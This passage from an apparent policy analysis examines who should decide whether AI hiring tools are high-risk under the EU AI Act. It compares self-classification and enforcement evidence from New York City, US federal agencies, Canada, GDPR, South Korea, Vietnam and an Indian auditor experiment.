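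The integrator should resolve the first kind of doubt. To resolve the second, it has to decide which uses to offer. It could sell the shift planner without access to employee data, or treat the whole product as high-risk because some customers will use that data. If it sells one flexible product without saying how customers should set it up, its classification may be right for some customers but not others.

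Schnitzer and colleagues built an online questionnaire that led users through the Act's rules so they could classify their own systems. They tested it with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Researchers observed 11 of them using it, and the other 67 used it alone.

The researchers saw several people misread a term and end up with the wrong class. Some who knew the term "safety component" from machinery law could easily apply the wrong definition, because the AI Act defines it differently. When the questionnaire asked about prohibited practices, several people considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for. Others weren't sure whether their software counted as an AI system at all.

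In the observed group, only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool alone. In the larger group, 21 of 67 people reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them mentioned the question about whether another EU law required an outside check of their product, which few engineers could answer without help. It matters for machinery and medical devices, but I wouldn't need to answer it to classify a ranking tool under Annex III.

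The study doesn't show how often such employees get the answer wrong. It also tested individuals without help from their company's lawyers, so it is a better guide to small firms than to large ones, although the participants may have had more technical training than the staff of a typical small firm. Most participants wanted examples and definitions. They also rated access to an expert very highly, but only about 9% clicked the button for an expert's contact details.

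AI systems can classify simple cases fairly well. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested automated classification on generated scenarios. Of the scenarios the system labelled high-risk, 82% were high-risk (precision), and it found 88% of all high-risk scenarios (recall). Real products are likely to be harder to classify, because a company's description may leave out a fact that determines whether the product is high-risk.

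None of these studies measured how often two qualified people, working separately, put the same product in the same class. The closest evidence comes from *AIReg-Bench* (2025), for which six people with legal training scored excerpts from technical documentation on a different question, whether a system complies with the high-risk requirements. In the worst case, three of them gave the risk management of a credit-scoring system scores of 1, 5 and 5. Their scores were usually much closer, but trained readers can reach opposite conclusions about the same document.

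### Telling mistakes from evasion

A wrong risk label alone doesn't show whether whoever applied it misunderstood the law or wanted to avoid it. Better guidance can prevent misunderstandings but does little about evasion. The reason for the error also affects whether the provider can be fined under Article 80.

The direction of the errors across many companies gives some evidence of whether confusion caused them. People who are merely confused should sometimes choose a class that is too high. In the institute's 2026 study, the language models disagreed with the final human labels for 58 start-ups and chose the stricter class for 57 of them. The models had no money at stake, and the instructions or the reviewers' own views may have caused this pattern, but it shows that difficult rules don't automatically produce lenient answers. If an authority checked a random sample of hiring tools and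 found that almost all the errors favoured the provider, confusion would be a poor explanation.

The errors of US sole traders follow this pattern, and the UK's experience with contractors' companies is a similar warning. Integrators are also sellers, and they save money by choosing the lower-risk label, although there are far fewer of them to check.

To judge a single company, an authority would have to look at how it reached its answer. If I's engineers call a feature "candidate ranking" in their internal messages, and the name changes to "application preparation" after a meeting about the AI Act but the code doesn't change, that would suggest evasion. An honest mistake would look more like the errors Schnitzer and colleagues observed, with a written assessment that describes the product accurately but misreads a term.

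Many cases will lie between the two. A company may have a real doubt about whether its CV summaries are "preparatory", ask two lawyers, and follow the advice that is cheaper to comply with. Nobody has lied, and the company has a competent legal opinion on file. More examples from the Commission would reduce such doubts, and Schnitzer and colleagues recommend an official catalogue of classified systems with the reasons for each classification. But a catalogue would also help companies copy the wording of an exempt product, so the examples need to describe what the software shows its users and how that affects the decision.

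## Should the deployer decide?

An integrator can describe what its software shows a recruiter, but only the employer can find out how the recruiter uses it. Suppose D's tool scores 200 applicants. One of D's recruiters reads every CV before looking at the scores, while another opens only the 20 CVs with the highest scores. Both have the same software and brochure, but the tool affects the second recruiter's applicants far more.

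D can also see changes that nobody told the integrator about. If D bought a tool to sort customer enquiries and its personnel department started using it on job applications, D's own staff would have made that change and could report it the same day.

How much the deployer's knowledge matters depends on the legal test. Under the AI Act, a tool sold for ranking applicants is high-risk even if recruiters pay little attention to the ranking, so the deployer's knowledge matters mainly when it puts a product to a new use. New York City and the US federal government instead consider how much weight the output carries in a decision, which only the deployer can determine. Both have left the classification to deployers for long enough to produce some evidence of how this works in practice.

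### What a small employer lacks

Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, advise customers not to rely unquestioningly on a vendor's classification, because how a customer deploys or modifies a system can change its legal treatment. But they also explain that customers struggle to check the classification, because a vendor may withhold information to protect its intellectual property or security, and the contract may give the customer no right to it. Compliance guidance also tends to assume that an organisation already has a list of its AI systems and specialists to assess them, which is more realistic for a multinational than for a small lender.

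Okoro and Radeljić studied organisations outside the EU, particularly African banks and technology companies, but a small firm in Lyon would have similar trouble. If it hires four people a year and pays €2,000 for legal advice on its CV tool, the advice costs €500 per hire. The firm would probably accept the integrator's answer on whether the tool is high-risk, or never ask.

### New York City's hiring law

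New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, imposes duties on employers and employment agencies but not on software vendors. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences in results between sexes and between racial and ethnic groups. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

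The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) takes this to mean that the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
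- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties. The test also makes it easy for an employer to avoid the law by how it describes its hiring process. Suppose D's written policy gives the score 30% of the weight, the CV 35% and the cover letter 35%. On paper, the law doesn't apply. But if a recruiter opens only the 20 applications with the highest scores, the other 180 are rejected on their scores alone. D could find this out by asking the recruiter, but it has little reason to.

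### Counting employers that comply

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to measure how employers had responded. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, a random sample from a list made up largely of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates.

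| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. It would be easy to conclude that about 95% were breaking the law, but an employer might have published nothing for several reasons:

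- It didn't use such a tool.
- It used one but had never heard of the law.
- It had decided that the law didn't cover its tool.
- It was still looking or waiting for an auditor.
- It had an audit but chose not to publish it.
- It sent notices to applicants by email or post.
- It had put the documents where the students couldn't find them.

Some of these omissions are breaches and others are lawful. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the rest broke the law. The missing documents don't show that employers misclassified their tools, whether dishonestly or by mistake.

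The researchers also emailed the employers through Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Most of these may well have been right, since firms with no such tool could reply most easily. One firm said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

The audits themselves provide better evidence of selective publication. Auditors calculate an "impact ratio" by dividing the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market would fall below that threshold, and several said they had clients who paid for an audit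 of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. These accounts are second-hand, but they are consistent with the small number of low ratios published.

Local Law 144 gives employers a good reason not to publish an audit. The law doesn't forbid using a tool with poor results, but a published audit could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If an audit cost $20,000 (an invented figure), publishing one would save an employer money only if the chance of having to pay a full year's fine were above about 4%. The risk of a lawsuit adds to the expected cost of publishing, so the chance would have to be higher still.

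A later search found more audits but left the same uncertainty. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits from 44 reports published by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. This software often includes AI, but a company may use it only to store applications, so nobody knows how many of the 98% needed an audit.

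Some employers instead stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The city had brought no enforcement actions by then.

### The state audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" after an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025. When auditors phoned the city's 311 information line with test questions and complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One operator told a caller to complain to the employer.

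DCWP had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, including doubts about the independence of the companies' auditors and the data they used. But Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 had already published audits, so they had, at least in practice, accepted that the law applied to them. The comparison shows that the city checked audits badly, but it doesn't show how many other employers had wrongly decided they didn't need one.

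The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relied mainly on complaints, which rarely reached it, so it was unlikely to find much evidence. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including handling complaints better and asking companies to demonstrate their tools. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, citing limited resources.

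This may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that its commissioner has made algorithmic decision-making an early focus. The law firm advises companies to list their hiring tools before the department contacts them.

### How US federal agencies decide

Federal agencies also classify their own uses of AI, but they must leave more of a record. Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the White House budget office (OMB), defines a use as "high-impact", with or without human oversight, if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

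1. The agency checks whether the use falls into one of 15 categories that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact. One of them covers decisions about federal employment, including screening applicants.
2. If the use is in a listed category but an official thinks it doesn't meet the definition, the official must explain this in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.
3. The chief AI officer can overturn the official's decision at any time, and must give the explanation to OMB on request.
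4. The agency generally has to publish a summary of the decision and its justification.

A high-impact use then needs testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained staff and a way for people to appeal. If the agency can't meet these requirements, it must stop the use unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Small, short pilot projects are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them.

The agency both deploys the tool and decides whether it is high-risk, but the official who wants the tool has to persuade someone else. Most private employers have no equivalent of the chief AI officer. Agencies also often classify products they did not build. Contractors were involved in 72% of fully deployed uses for which developer information was available, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

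The latest inventory, for 2025, lists 3,611 AI uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies labelled 445 of them, about 12%, high-impact. The inventory leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

Agencies decided that another 110 uses "presumed high-impact" were not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That is about one for every four they labelled high-impact. Many agencies said this was because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this test could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

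Brookings compared the new labels with those from 2024, when the Biden administration used a broader test. It could match just over 1,000 uses. Agencies kept an equivalent label on 175 of the uses they had previously flagged as affecting rights or safety, and removed it from 32. They moved eight uses to a higher-risk label. Nine of the 32 downgraded uses were for law enforcement at the Department of Justice, and the downgraded uses included a system for sorting threats at FBI field offices.

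These figures suggest that most agencies didn't use the narrower definition as an excuse to drop the label. They don't show that the labels were right, because nobody independently classified the same uses. Applying the label also didn't ensure that agencies met the requirements attached to it, since more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing their risks.

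### Labels that changed near the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements for high-impact uses or stop them. Several changed their labels around that time, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Environmental Protection Agency decided a records management system was not high-impact after all. The Department of Energy did the same for two uses at one laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365.

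The new labels may be correct, though the timing looks suspicious. An office assistant that drafts emails is hardly the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. The deadline may have led an agency to look for a way to avoid the requirements, or led someone there to read the definition properly for the first time. Without the agency's reasons, outsiders can't tell which happened.

The Department of Homeland Security's changes are harder to defend. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares the department's January inventory with its July update:

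| Use | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile identity checks for travellers | No longer high-impact; details of safeguards removed | None |
| Visa database with facial recognition | No longer high-impact | It works as a search tool and is not a principal basis for decisions |
| Licence plate tracking | Still high-impact, but moved back to a pilot; details of safeguards removed | None |
| Airport screening tool | Newly high-impact | None |
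| AI screening of CVs for immigration enforcement jobs | High-impact, now retired | None |

The licence plate tool shows that an agency can label a tool correctly and still avoid the minimum requirements, because pilots are exempt. The tool was treated as a pilot even though the department had said it became operational in September 2025. The CV screener is the case most like D's ranking tool. The agency labelled it high-impact, which the list of uses presumed to be high-impact suggests was correct, and withdrew it within months of first using it.

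We know about all five changes only because the department has to list its uses, including many it considers low-risk. But OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify on a form that they have certain common commercial uses instead of listing each one, unless they decide that a particular use is high-impact. If an official wrongly decides that a chatbot is not high-impact, it may never be listed individually.

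### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments have less room to argue over a phrase such as "principal basis". Before a department uses an automated system to make or support an administrative decision about someone, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, and publish the results. The questions cover matters such as the kind of decision, how easily the department could reverse its effects and where the data comes from.

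Each answer earns points, and the total as a percentage of the maximum determines the impact level. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV up to 100%. A department that scores at least 80% on the questions about safeguards gets a 15% reduction in its total. A system with a raw score of 55% would then fall from Level III to Level II, so a human would no longer have to make the final decision.

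A published questionnaire lets a critic dispute a particular answer, for example by pointing out that a refused benefit is harder to reverse than the department said. Officials can also answer 20 factual questions more easily than one legal question. But the department still supplies the answers, and it knows that a difference of a few points in the score can remove a duty. It also decides whether a system makes or supports a decision at all, so published scores can't reveal a system for which nobody completed the questionnaire.

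### Employers already do this for personal data

Deployers in the EU have had to make a similar judgment since 2018 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It puts most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For job applicants' data, this is normally the employer. If a planned use is likely to create a high risk for people, the controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before that use begins.

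The GDPR always requires an assessment for some uses, such as a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. National authorities also publish lists of uses that need one. For anything else, D has to judge the risk itself, with advice from its data protection officer if it has one. A wrong decision can cost D up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

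This weakens the argument that classification would be an entirely new burden for deployers. An employer that has assessed its ranking tool under the GDPR has already written down what the tool does, to whom, and why. But "high risk" means different things in the two laws. A database holding thousands of applicants' medical details might need a data protection assessment even if the AI that sorts it is exempt under the AI Act.

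A wrong answer is also easier to correct under the GDPR. If D realises late that it needed an assessment, it can pause the tool and write one, whereas a product that turns out to be high-risk under the AI Act may need tests and documentation that only the supplier could have produced. But the GDPR doesn't require D to publish its assessment or register a decision not to make one, so outsiders face the same problem as the students in New York.

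### When an instruction sets the purpose

The case for letting the deployer decide is strongest for general-purpose agents. An AI agent plans and carries out a series of steps with little human involvement, using other software such as email or a database. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. Most agents have much the same internal design, so the design is little help in judging whether one is high-risk. For example, a customer service agent that processes refunds is not normally high-risk, but it can become so if a company uses it in credit or insurance decisions.

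Suppose D's office manager uses an agent to book a train in the morning. In the afternoon, the manager gives it a folder of job applications and types, "Pick the ten best and invite them to interview." The agent reads the CVs, ranks them, checks the calendar and sends the invitations. M finished testing its model months ago, and the integrator sold the agent as an office assistant. The manager has put the agent to a high-risk use with one instruction, and D is the only company that could have known beforehand.

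Nannini and colleagues say that a provider's basic task is to list all of an agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. An integrator can make this list for an agent that only schedules interviews. For a general office agent, the list depends on what D connects it to and what D's staff ask for, so the integrator would have to guess.

But the person who types the instruction rarely understands the law. The office manager may never have heard of the high-risk list, just as hiring managers in British government departments answered tax questions without knowing what the contracts said. D could ask earlier whether the deployment is high-risk, when its IT staff decide which folders and programs the agent can access. Giving an agent access to the applicant database is deliberate, leaves a record, and happens far less often than typing an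 instruction.

Even if the deployer correctly decides that a use is high-risk, it may be too late to do anything except stop. If the office manager realised that ranking applicants was high-risk, D couldn't add risk management and a conformity assessment that afternoon. It would have to rank the applicants by hand or buy a product made for the purpose.

### Has D changed the purpose?

Under the AI Act, a deployer becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, but it is hard to tell when this has happened with an AI agent. In the following cases, the supplier has consistently excluded high-risk uses.

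| D's instruction | What the agent does | Has D changed the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| "Find an hour for each of these three interviews" | Compares calendars | No |
| "Score every new application and save the result", as a standing instruction | Scores all applicants from then on | Yes |
| "Which of these five looks strongest?", typed once | Compares five people | Unclear, because this may be a single misuse |
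| "Deal with my inbox while I'm away" | Finds applications and rejects the weaker ones | Unclear, because nobody at D mentioned hiring |

The last case fits the law worst. The agent evaluated applicants on its own, as a step towards emptying the inbox. D gave it the inbox and the freedom to act, so it seems fair to hold D responsible for the result. But a court could find that D "modified" the purpose only by treating a vague instruction as covering everything the agent might reasonably do to carry it out. Under that reading, almost any broad instruction could turn an employer into a provider, but without it an employer could avoid the role by keeping its instructions vague.

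Repeated use can also turn an AI system into a hiring tool. Comparing five applicants once may be misuse, but a recruiter who asks the same question every Friday for a year is using the system as a hiring tool. There is no clear point at which this change happens, and D might notice it only if it kept a record of what its staff asked. When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

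As with M's chatbot, the answer also depends on how the supplier presented the agent. If the supplier already offered it for hiring, D has not changed its purpose. An employer therefore has to read its supplier's marketing to find out whether it has itself become a provider.

### Which deployers classify well?

None of these schemes has measured accuracy directly, by having experts classify a random sample of the same uses. They do show how much a deployer has to reveal when it decides the heavier duties don't apply.

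| Rule | What the deployer must publish after deciding "no" |
|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Nothing |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Usually an inventory entry, with reasons if the use is in a listed category |
| Canada's assessment | The questionnaire results, if it accepts that the system makes or supports decisions |
| GDPR | Nothing |

The deployers best suited to decide are large organisations in which someone other than the tool's buyer reviews the answer and the reason for any "no" is recorded in writing. The Department of Veterans Affairs labelled more uses high-impact than any other agency, although each label brought extra work, and told FedScoop that it had met the requirements. Its updated inventory had entries in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It also moved four uses back to an earlier stage or retired them, which exempted them from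 the requirements, so its record is good but not perfect. The Department of Homeland Security had the same rules and a similar structure but still removed a label without giving a reason, which suggests that size and procedure help only if someone insists on an explanation.

A small employer that buys a finished hiring tool is poorly placed to decide whether its use is high-risk. It lacks the supplier's information, seldom has a lawyer to ask, and saves money if it decides the use is not high-risk. It can much better answer a narrower question about its own conduct, such as whether anyone has connected a general-purpose agent to job applications or told it to score people. The employer needs no technical documentation to answer that, and no supplier could answer it without reading the employer's messages if the use began with an instruction typed in the employer's own office.

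## Can the decision be shared or checked?

Since the integrator and the employer each know part of what a tool does, a law could require each to report only the facts it has and let an authority compare the reports. It could also bring in an outsider to check, or give rejected applicants a way to object.

### Two declarations

Under a system of matched declarations, the integrator would tell the authority before the first sale what its product does, which uses it permits and which risk class it has chosen. The deployer would state once a year what it uses the product for. The authority's software would then check the two declarations for contradictions. On its form, the deployer should report facts, such as whether recruiters see a score, rather than choose a legal class.

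| I declares | D declares | What the authority should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts CVs, gives no scores | Recruiters see a score for each applicant | Find out whether I described the product wrongly or D changed it |
| Sorts CVs, gives no scores | Recruiters see no scores | Nothing, apart from random checks |
| Ranks applicants | Recruiters ignore the ranking | Keep the high-risk class |
| Office assistant, not for hiring | Staff use it to score applicants | Treat D as the probable new provider |

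The authority could never find the case in the last row from I's declaration alone.

In the earlier threshold model, the high-risk duties cost the integrator €200,000, and it loses €1 million if the authority catches a wrong "low" label. If the authority catches 5% of wrong labels by itself and the deployer's answers expose just over a third of the rest, the chance of detection rises to 40%.

| Situation | Chance of detection | Average loss from a false "low" | Effect on I of choosing a false "low" |
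|---|---|---|---|
| No second declaration | 5% | €50,000 | Gains €150,000 |
| D's answers often expose I | 40% | €400,000 | Loses €200,000 |
| I and D agree on a false answer | 5% | €50,000 | Gains €150,000, which it can share with D |

In the second row, the threshold falls from 4 to 0.5, so the integrator picks the more likely class. In the third row, the integrator could take €50,000 off the deployer's price and still be €100,000 better off than if it had been honest. The authority may even do worse than it did without the declarations, because two matching forms make the tool look safe and could move it down the inspection list.

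An integrator with many customers would find it harder to get them all to give the same account. If each customer has a 1% chance of contradicting the integrator, the chance that at least one does is 63% with 100 customers and over 99% with 500. These figures assume that customers answer independently, but the integrator could send them all a completed form to sign. An authority might also dismiss a single contradictory answer as a clerical error. Asking each customer for a screenshot of what its recruiters see would make copying harder.

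Honest mistakes will also produce contradictions. Suppose 10,000 employers file declarations, 500 of them about wrongly labelled tools. If half of those 500 contradict the integrator, and 5% of the other 9,500 do so by mistake, the authority has 725 cases to investigate. About one in three of them (250) would involve a wrongly labelled tool, compared with one in 20 if the authority chose employers at random.

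The forms are cheap. If each of a product's 500 customers spends an hour a year on them, the total is €20,000 at €40 an hour, the rate the European Commission used for registration. But the system does little about over-classification. If the integrator cautiously labels a harmless database "high-risk" and the deployer describes it accurately, the authority has evidence of an error but little reason to spend an inspector's time on it.

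### Responsible until it gives reasons

Under the AI Act, a company that never accepts that its product is on the high-risk list has nothing to document or register. Default liability would make silence the most expensive choice instead. In British tax law, the client owes a contractor's tax until it passes on a status decision with reasons. An AI law could apply the same idea to any product that handles job applications:

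1. The law treats M as the supplier of a high-risk system, and so makes it help I with documentation and testing, until I gives M a reasoned statement that the product is not high-risk.
2. It treats I as the provider of a high-risk system until I gives D the same statement.
3. It treats D as responsible for its own use until D confirms in writing that this use matches I's description.

The first step would change M's position most. M now does best if it never asks what its customers sell, but under this rule it would have to help every customer with a hiring product if it hadn't asked what that customer sells.

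A reasoned statement might cost the integrator €2,000 in legal fees, compared with €200,000 for the high-risk duties, so nearly every integrator would write one, and a false statement would cost no more than a true one. The law would have to return responsibility to the integrator if the facts in the statement were wrong, or if the integrator had copied its reasons from a template that didn't fit the product. The authority would still have to discover this, but it could start by comparing the signed description with the software. The integrator would also find it harder to claim an innocent mistake.

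Makers of harmless products would have to write statements too. If 1,000 products handle job applications and 200 of them are high-risk, the makers of the other 800 would spend €1.6 million on them. Some employers might also refuse to buy from a small firm whose statement looked less professional than a large competitor's, which would have the same effect as over-classifying its product.

A dishonest integrator could sell through a reseller with no assets and pass the responsibility down to it. In the equivalent tax case, HMRC can recover the money from the first agency in the chain. An AI authority would need a similar power to hold the integrator responsible.

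### Asking the ministry in South Korea

A company unsure whether its AI is high-risk could also ask the authority before selling it. South Korea has allowed this since its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act's more heavily regulated class, "high-impact" AI, includes AI used for judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as decisions about jobs and loans (CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025).

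The company has to attempt an answer itself before it asks. A column by the lawyer Lee Keun-woo, *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), explains the procedure:

1. The company checks whether its AI works in one of the listed areas. The use matters, not the industry, so a maker of car parts that selects staff with AI falls in the hiring area.
2. It considers how serious and frequent the risk is, what would happen if the AI malfunctioned, and how far people really intervene. A tool that corrects spelling in CVs differs from one that ranks applicants, even if a manager signs off the ranking.
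3. It records its reasons, including when it concludes that the AI is not high-impact.
4. If it still can't tell, it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the class, and must enclose a description of the product and an outline of the training data.

The ministry's draft rules of November 2025 gave it 30 days to answer, according to a column in Asia Business Daily. The ministry can extend that period, so the column advises companies to allow for the wait in their launch plans. The ministry also supports a free help desk, which gives advice but doesn't decide a system's risk class.

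조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reports 461 online consultations with the help desk by late September 2026, 117 of them about whether a system was high-impact. These are evidence that companies were unsure, but they were not formal requests for confirmation, so they don't show how well the confirmation procedure works. A law professor quoted in the same article thinks "significant impact" can mean different things from different points of view and wants binding legislation to define it. The government is revising its guideline and aims to finish in January 2027, with a deadline of mid-2027, according to 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026).

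Whether asking saves money depends on enforcement. Suppose an integrator thinks its tool is 50% likely to be high-impact, with the same invented costs as before. If the authority catches 40% of wrong labels, labelling the tool either "high" or "low" without asking costs €200,000 on average. Asking first costs only €100,000 on average, because the integrator pays for the duties only if the answer is "high". If the authority catches 5%, labelling the tool "low" without asking costs €25,000 on average and asking still costs €100,000, so a company that cared only about money wouldn't ask.

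South Korea is closer to the second case for now. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government briefing for exporters, says the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as a death. The duties still apply. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to tell users in advance about high-impact AI or for ignoring an order to correct a breach. It lists no separate fine for a wrong classification.

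Confirmation can correct honest errors in both directions. For example, a company that is told its system is "not high-impact" can stop doing needless work. But confirmation also takes staff: if 1,000 companies asked in a year and each case took one person two days, the ministry would need about nine people who did nothing else. The ministry could save some of that work by publishing its answers with reasons, so that companies with similar products didn't have to ask.

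A less honest company could describe only a version of its product with the scores switched off, get a favourable answer and show it to every customer. A confirmation should therefore cover only the product as the company described it, and lapse when the product changes.

Some companies may not think they have to decide whether their AI is high-risk. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports a warning by the lawyer Kang Ji-won about a lender that builds its own AI to assess loan applications. The Korean duties fall on businesses that provide AI, or products and services that use it. The lender could argue that it provides loans and only uses the AI internally, so it is neither an AI developer nor an AI service business. Kang doesn't endorse this reading, but wants the law to rule it out. The EU's definition of a provider makes this argument harder, because it includes a company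 that puts its own system into service under its own name.

### How Vietnam divides the task

The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) links the provider and the deployer more firmly. The provider classifies its system as low-, medium- or high-risk before putting it into service, and the deployer may "inherit" that classification. If the deployer changes or integrates the system in a way that creates new or higher risks, it must work with the provider to classify the system again.

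Suppose a deployer buys an integrator's database tool and modifies it to score applicants. EU law would treat the deployer as the provider, while Vietnamese law would have it discuss the new use with the integrator. That makes sense when the integrator has the documents and the engineers. But the integrator may not want to discuss a use it never intended, and Article 10 of the Vietnamese law doesn't specify who decides if the two disagree. The deployer could also keep the change secret, as it could in the EU.

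The provider must prepare a file for a medium- or high-risk system and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of the class through an online portal. A provider that can't determine the class can ask the ministry for guidance. The authorities can order a new classification or suspend the system if they find a dishonest declaration.

Under Vietnam's AI law, a provider that classifies its system as low-risk doesn't have to prepare a file or submit a notification. The law only encourages developers of low-risk systems to publish basic information. An integrator that falsely labels its ranking tool "low" therefore leaves less for an inspector to examine than one that honestly labels it "medium". The law also requires an independent body to certify some high-risk systems, listed by the prime minister, before they are used, but that body may never see a system whose provider has called it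 low-risk.

### Auditors that the factory didn't choose

An outside assessor could look at a product before anyone relies on the label, but the assessor needs a reason to be accurate. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with factories in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, the state had required its more polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the results were unreliable. Plants could shop for a lenient auditor, and audits often cost less than the measurements would have, which suggests some auditors never took them.

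The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a reformed system.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew about | 20% of readings, without warning |
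| Pay for accuracy | No | In the second year, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Engineering colleges took the repeat measurements, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Late in the second year, they also measured pollution at a sample of plants in the usual system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

Under the usual system, 29% of audit readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, and many of the reported figures were just below it. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to make such a false report. The plants they audited then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

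Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues still found the difference when they compared each firm with itself. The reform therefore didn't work simply by bringing in more honest people. But all its parts were introduced together, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment, the higher fee or the repeat measurements mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. With repeat measurements alone, for example, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient if plants could choose whether to rehire them.

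For hiring tools, the authority could charge integrators a standard fee, assign an assessor at random and send a second assessor to one product in five. If each assessment cost €5,000, the second assessments would raise the average to €6,000 per product, which is small compared with the cost of meeting the high-risk duties. Letting assessors compete on price would lower fees but make the assessments less reliable, because assessors who checked less could charge less.

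Paying assessors according to how well they agree with an accurate second assessment could reduce both overrating and underrating of risk, since they would have no reason to say "high" to be safe. But instruments can measure sulphur dioxide, while two competent assessors may disagree about whether a tool that summarises CVs is high-risk. Paying them to agree could teach them to guess the usual answer instead of examining the product. The payment would work better for factual findings, such as whether the tool orders applicants by suitability.

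The factories also knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their equipment more cleanly that day. I could similarly show the assessor a version without the ranking. The second assessor should therefore visit a customer without warning and look at the version its recruiters use.

In each of the experiment's two years, about 30% of the plants under the reformed system submitted no audit, roughly the same share as under the usual one. Some had closed or changed their products, and others denied that the audit rules covered them. Better auditors can't correct a company that never lets them in, so an authority that relied on assessors would have to send some of them to products that nobody had declared high-risk.

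### Registers and complaints from applicants

A rejected applicant has the strongest interest in exposing a false "low" label but usually has the least information. A public register helps a little. If I has registered its tool as exempt, an applicant, a trade union or a competitor can compare the entry with I's advertising. But an applicant needs the product's name to find the entry, and D's rejection letter probably doesn't give it.

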